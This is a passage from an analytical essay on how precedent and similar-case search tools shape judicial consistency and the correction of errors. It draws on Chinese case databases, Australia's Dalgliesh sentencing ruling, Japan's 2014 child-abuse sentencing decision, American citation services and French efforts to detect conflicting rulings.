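The Court Answers Platform may tie the two levels together more closely. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, a judge with a legal question needs approval from the court's leaders to send it to the court one level up. A judge there drafts the reply without hearing from either side's lawyers, probably under great time pressure. Officially, the answers are for reference only and concern abstract points of law, but users say many questions closely follow the facts of a particular case.

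Suppose an intermediate court in Sichuan asks the province's high court whether a loan clause is valid, and the high court says yes. The borrower loses and appeals to the high court, perhaps without knowing that a colleague of the appeal judges has already answered the question. A lower judge who follows the answer has less reason to fear reversal, which helps consistency, but the high court no longer considers the question afresh on appeal.

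The platform can also help with correction, because the Supreme People's Court can see from the questions where lower judges are unsure and issue a general rule, which can correct a mistake in every court at once. The court drew on the questions in a judicial interpretation it issued on 30 December 2025.

### An Australian court that found a mistake and left it

The High Court of Australia's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Dalgliesh (a pseudonym)* (2017) concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to sexual offences against his partner's two daughters. One of them, aged 13, became pregnant. Victorian state law classes the offence that led to the pregnancy as incest, with a maximum sentence of 25 years in prison. The trial judge imposed three and a half years for it, and the prosecution appealed, arguing that the sentence was manifestly inadequate.

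Victoria's Court of Appeal considered 12 earlier incest cases involving pregnancy, with sentences of four to seven years. It placed two of them in the worst category, and those offenders had received six years and four years for the offence. It concluded that the sentence under appeal, three and a half years, "though extremely lenient", was not wholly outside the permissible range, and dismissed the appeal.

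In the second half of the same judgment, the appeal judges found that the whole range was too low, which they called an error in principle. They thought the right sentence here was significantly more than seven years, but they left the existing sentence in place and told courts to impose higher ones in future. They thought consistency required them to leave it, and that a man who pleads guilty does so expecting the usual sentence.

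All five High Court judges disagreed. Three of them wrote jointly that state law requires a judge to consider current sentencing practices, but only as one factor among many. They said that applying legal principles consistently does not require a court to keep to a range that contradicts those principles. They also rejected the argument about expectations, because an offender can expect only a just sentence according to law. The High Court sent the case back for the Court of Appeal to decide again.

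This leaves little room for a court to announce a longer sentence and apply it only later. The three judges even doubted, without deciding, that Victorian law lets a court issue general guidance that plays no part in the case before it. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Courts Agree on Need to Increase Sentencing for Incest* (2017) presents how to raise sentences as the real dispute, since the courts agreed that they should rise.

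The High Court also explained where the low range came from. In *Kaye*, in 1986, appeal judges cut a six-year sentence for incest to four and a half years because the usual sentence was lower and the average was probably about three years. The chief justice at the time said that many members of the public would want harsher punishment. In 1997 the legislature raised the maximum from 20 years to 25, but sentences stayed anomalously low, which the three judges attributed to the "gravitational pull" of *Kaye*.

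This is a real example of lock-in that lasted about thirty years. The judges in *Kaye* corrected a sentence after comparing it with the average, much as a deviation alert would prompt a judge to do today, but nobody asked whether the average was right.

### A Japanese sentence far above the range

On 24 July 2014, the Supreme Court of Japan ruled on the sentences of a couple in Osaka prefecture who had repeatedly abused their 20-month-old daughter. She died after the father struck her on the head. The law allowed between 3 and 20 years in prison, and prosecutors asked for ten for each parent. The trial court, which included six citizens sitting as lay judges, sentenced each to 15 years, which was unusually long for this kind of case.

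The trial court knew that its sentence was out of line with earlier ones. Japanese courts have a search system that shows the spread of past sentences, but the trial court chose not to rely on it. It said the system held too few cases and did not show everything the earlier courts had weighed, so the court could not check whether those sentences were sound or compare them accurately with this case. The court cited recent changes in child-protection law and rising public concern, and concluded that courts should punish such abuse more severely. The appeal court upheld the sentences, partly because past results are only a reference.

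*Sentencing of Parents who Kill Children in Japan* (Umeda, 2014) lists 13 other cases from 2002 to 2014 in which a child died of abuse. In the seven with the same main charge, injury resulting in death, sentences ranged from 5 to 11 years. None of the 13 courts imposed a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested. The list isn't exhaustive, but the 15-year sentence clearly stands out from it.

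The Supreme Court reduced the father's sentence to ten years and the mother's to eight, because she had not carried out the fatal attack. It agreed that past sentences do not have the force of law and that lay judges may change the general sentencing level. But it held that punishments must also be fair relative to one another, so judges and lay judges should begin with a shared understanding of the rough sentencing trend. To depart from that trend, they must give concrete and persuasive reasons. The court found no such reasons here. It did not decide whether the trial court's complaints about the search system were justified.

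Justice Shiraki, in a supplementary opinion, described how the level could legitimately change. He said the professional judges should explain to the lay judges what past courts took into account and why their sentences are a sensible starting point. If the group then discusses the case properly and still departs from the trend, the trend will move as such decisions accumulate. Without that explanation, Shiraki thought, the discussion becomes an exchange of intuitions.

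An editorial in The Japan Times (2014) accepted that the ruling might restrain lay judges' tendency to punish harshly, but warned that too much emphasis on precedent would defeat the purpose of having lay judges. Umeda doubts that a better explanation would have persuaded these lay judges.

The Supreme Court of Japan later took a similar approach to capital punishment. In February 2015, it upheld two rulings that had overturned death sentences from lay-judge trials, the first time it had nullified such sentences (The Japan Times, 2015). In one case, it noted that the killing was not premeditated and found no "concrete or persuasive grounds" for the penalty. In the other, the trial panel had discussed the sentencing trend and a leading 1983 precedent, so consulting past cases was not enough to prevent reversal.

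### A judge with six similar cases

The two rulings had different outcomes but similar reasoning. Neither court treated past sentences as binding, and neither accepted that a sentence was right just because it fell within some range. That range came from past sentences in the case before Victoria's Court of Appeal and from the statute in the case before the Japanese appeal court.

Suppose the judge sentencing the robber finds six sentences of 60 months and works out that they all gave too much weight to the same detail. Both the Australian and Japanese rulings would allow a sentence of 36 months instead. Under the Australian ruling, the judge can't impose 60 months just to match the earlier sentences. Under the Japanese ruling, the judge must start at 60 months and justify any departure, but showing that the earlier judges misread the criminal code is a very concrete reason.

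The Japanese and Australian approaches differ if the judge only has a feeling that 60 months is too long. The Japanese approach would probably bring the judge back towards 60. An Australian judge could treat the six sentences as one factor and still choose a lower figure, although an appeal court might disagree.

The courts' different reasons also explain much of the difference in results. Victoria's appeal judges compared the range with the maximum penalty, the gravity of the offence and the harm to victims, and found it did not fit them. The Japanese trial court relied largely on general changes in law and opinion.

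Under the Japanese rule, judges must explain a sentence that departs from the trend, but need give no special explanation for one that follows it. This filters out arbitrary sentences when the trend is sound. When the trend is wrong, the first judges to depart from it do extra work and risk reversal. The gradual change Shiraki describes also requires later judges to find these departures. If 5% of judgments depart from the old level and software shows six judgments at random, only about 26% of searches (1 − 0.95⁶) will include a departure.

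### Overruling a rule, and what happens to the sentences

Overruling has a wider effect than an appeal because it means every court should stop following a decision. In *Dalgliesh*, two of the five judges, Gageler and Gordon, listed six earlier decisions of Victoria's Court of Appeal, with paragraph numbers, and wrote that these were wrong and "not to be followed or applied". Software could easily match such a list to a database.

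But those six decisions concerned the rule that past sentences set limits. The 12 sentences of four to seven years were not binding, so courts had nothing to overrule, and they remain accurate records of what courts imposed. A program that calculates the usual sentence would keep showing the old level until enough new sentences had replaced the old ones. To correct the level in the search results, someone would have to mark every sentence from before October 2017 or leave them out of the average.

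*Kaye* is harder to flag because the three judges who criticised it did not formally overrule it. They called it "remarkable, even for its own time". A reader understands from this that nobody should rely on *Kaye*, but a program that searches for the word "overruled" would miss the criticism.

### Withdrawing a Guiding Case

On 29 December 2020, China's Supreme People's Court issued a notice telling courts to stop consulting Guiding Cases 9 and 20 from 1 January 2021, the day the new Civil Code took effect. These were the first Guiding Cases it had withdrawn. The court referred to the Civil Code, other laws and the courts' practical experience, but did not give a separate reason for each case.

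Guiding Case 9, from 2012, concerned a company that had lost its business licence. Its shareholders never wound it up, and its property and account books disappeared. The court made all the shareholders liable for the company's debts, including two who said they had taken no part in running it. In the following years, speculators bought the old debts of defunct companies very cheaply and sued the shareholders for the full amount. In November 2019, the Supreme People's Court wrote in a summary of a national judges' conference that some courts had extended shareholders' liability too far, and it set out defences for small shareholders who had taken no part in management.

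Guiding Case 9 stayed in force for another thirteen months. During that time, judges had to follow it in similar cases, even though the conference summary pointed towards a narrower rule. The summary did not release them from the Guiding Case, because only a statute, a judicial interpretation or a newer Guiding Case could do that.

Guiding Case 20, a patent case from 2013, allowed people to keep using a product made after a patent application was published but before the patent was granted, although the patent owner could claim a fee for that earlier period.

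The notice also provided that the judgments in the two cases, and all judgments that had followed them, remained valid. This protects people who relied on those judgments, but a shareholder who had paid a speculator's claim got no refund. Because the later judgments are still in force, they also still count as similar cases under the 2020 rules. Many judges use a Guiding Case's wording without naming it, so a program that looks for its number won't find their judgments. A judge can then follow a withdrawn rule through an ordinary judgment that doesn't cite the rule's source.

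### Removing a reference case

The Case Database rules let editors remove or update reference cases, a process that China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024) calls "dynamic adjustment".

The database generally holds no more than two reference cases on a legal issue, so editors can remove a mistaken answer completely by removing one or two cases. On China Judgments Online, the same mistake might appear in hundreds of judgments. With so few cases, however, the database may contain no conflicting case to make a judge doubt a mistaken one.

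Outsiders can't easily tell how often editors remove cases from the database. It grew from 4,338 cases in late 2024 to 5,216 in December 2025, but this net increase of 878 doesn't show how many cases were removed. Judges who relied on a case need to know if it is later removed, so a public notice like the one for Guiding Cases 9 and 20 would help them more than an unannounced deletion.

Courts may have little reason to report their own mistakes. Finder notes that local courts proudly announce when the database accepts one of their cases, and infers that acceptance helps their performance figures. A court that asked the editors to remove its case would give up that credit.

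### Citation services

American lawyers pay companies to tell them whether a case is still good law. Frank Shepard began selling lists of later citations to cases in 1873. The main services are now Shepard's, on LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. They link each case to the later decisions that cite it, label how the later court treated it, and put a warning symbol next to a case that a court has overruled or reversed.

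In *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), the law librarian Paul Hellyer checked how three citation services labelled later decisions that treated a case negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of these decisions, and BCite, Bloomberg Law's service, more than two-thirds.

Suppose a service missed one in three decisions that deserved a warning, and two of the six judgments on a judge's screen deserved one. The judge would see both warnings only 44% of the time (⅔ × ⅔). A judge who knows that the system gives warnings may also trust an unmarked case more than if it gave none.

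A current language model would probably interpret later decisions more accurately than the tools of 2018, but only if it has access to them, and Chinese databases often lack the ruling that overturned a judgment. No published test appears to measure how reliably Chinese search tools flag judgments that were reversed or that followed a withdrawn Guiding Case.

### Finding decisions that conflict

If courts disagree about a legal question, at least one of them is wrong, so conflicting decisions are a good place to look for mistakes. In China, judges are supposed to report conflicts they find, but they can't find one without seeing decisions on both sides. An ordinary list of the six most similar cases may show only one side.

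France's Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, has tried to search more systematically for conflicts, meaning rulings that apply the same legal text differently. Its staff first find similar rulings by hand, using summaries and chains of keywords written by experts. Many rulings have neither, and experts do not always choose the same keywords.

Charmet, Cherichi and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Labelling and Similarity Prediction in Legal Texts*, trained models to write the missing keyword chains. Adding the predicted keywords brought the program's similarity scores closer to the judgements of people who had read the rulings. This helps with finding similar rulings, but someone still has to read them to see whether they conflict.

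A conflict search would not have flagged the level of incest sentences in Victoria, because all 12 were low. Conflict searches work best early, before judges start copying one another's decisions.

### Showing the whole range

In the robbery experiment by Wang and colleagues, the choice of which few similar cases to display clearly affected sentences. Showing judges every similar case would remove that choice, but no experiment seems to have compared this with showing a short list, so how judges would respond is a guess.

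Experience in courts is less encouraging. Graphs of past sentences did not by themselves make robbery sentences consistent in New South Wales. The Japanese trial court distrusted a display of the whole spread of sentences because it did not show what the earlier courts had weighed. Judges may also treat the top and bottom of a range as limits. In *Dalgliesh*, the High Court quoted an earlier Victorian judgment that warned against judges being "capped and collared" by past sentences in this way.

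A better graph would include the statutory minimum and maximum. The heaviest of the 12 Victorian sentences was seven years, or 28% of the 25-year maximum, and the sentence under appeal was three and a half years, or 14%. That sentence looks slightly low on a graph that runs from four to seven years, but a graph that runs to 25 would show that all the sentences were near the bottom of the range, and a judge might ask why.

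### Recording reasons, and the judge's own view

China's search reports already record how a judge used similar cases. They would help more with correction if judges also had to explain departures from those cases in a standard form that others could search. The Beijing prosecutors' office has adopted something like this for its own work. Its guidelines (2023) require a search when a planned decision may conflict with final decisions by the same or a higher office in similar cases. They also cover documents in which a prosecutor compares the proposed outcome with the search results and explains whether they match. The guidelines don't apply to judges, and nobody appears to have published a study of their effects.

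Asking for reasons only from judges who depart makes following easier than thinking. Courts could ask for one sentence of explanation either way.

Having judges write down a provisional view before they see the search results would be more useful. If the judges in the cascade example had done this, a higher court could have counted their independent views even after their judgments had all begun to agree.

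Shenzhen's judges already reach a provisional decision before the software drafts reasons, so it is practical for judges to record a first view before they search for similar cases. But a judge whose superiors will see that record may write down whatever the database is likely to show instead of an honest view, especially if the record counts in performance reviews. Courts could keep first views out of those reviews and release only totals. No court seems to have tried this, so its benefit is still theoretical.

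### Letting the parties answer

Courts could give both sides the judge's list of similar cases before the decision, with a few days to comment. This would take time and would be most worthwhile where the similar cases could change the result.

Article 21 of the Case Database rules, as translated by Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, requires a court to respond in its reasoning when prosecutors, parties or their lawyers rely on a case from the database. The duty does not cover cases the judge found. Courts mostly ignore a similar duty for Guiding Cases, so higher courts would have to enforce the new one more firmly for it to matter.

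AI assistance makes disclosure more important and more difficult. China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026) covers a Supreme People's Court seminar on international commercial disputes held in September 2026. Huang Meiling of the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law said there that courts should tell parties about AI's role in their case and let them challenge inaccurate outputs. John Thomas, who heads Qatar's international court, asked how much of this a judgment should disclose.

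A court can easily give the parties a list of six similar cases. When a model has been trained on past judgments, as in Shenzhen, there is no list, and the parties can contest only the reasons in the draft judgment. To do that, they would need to see the draft while the judge could still change it.
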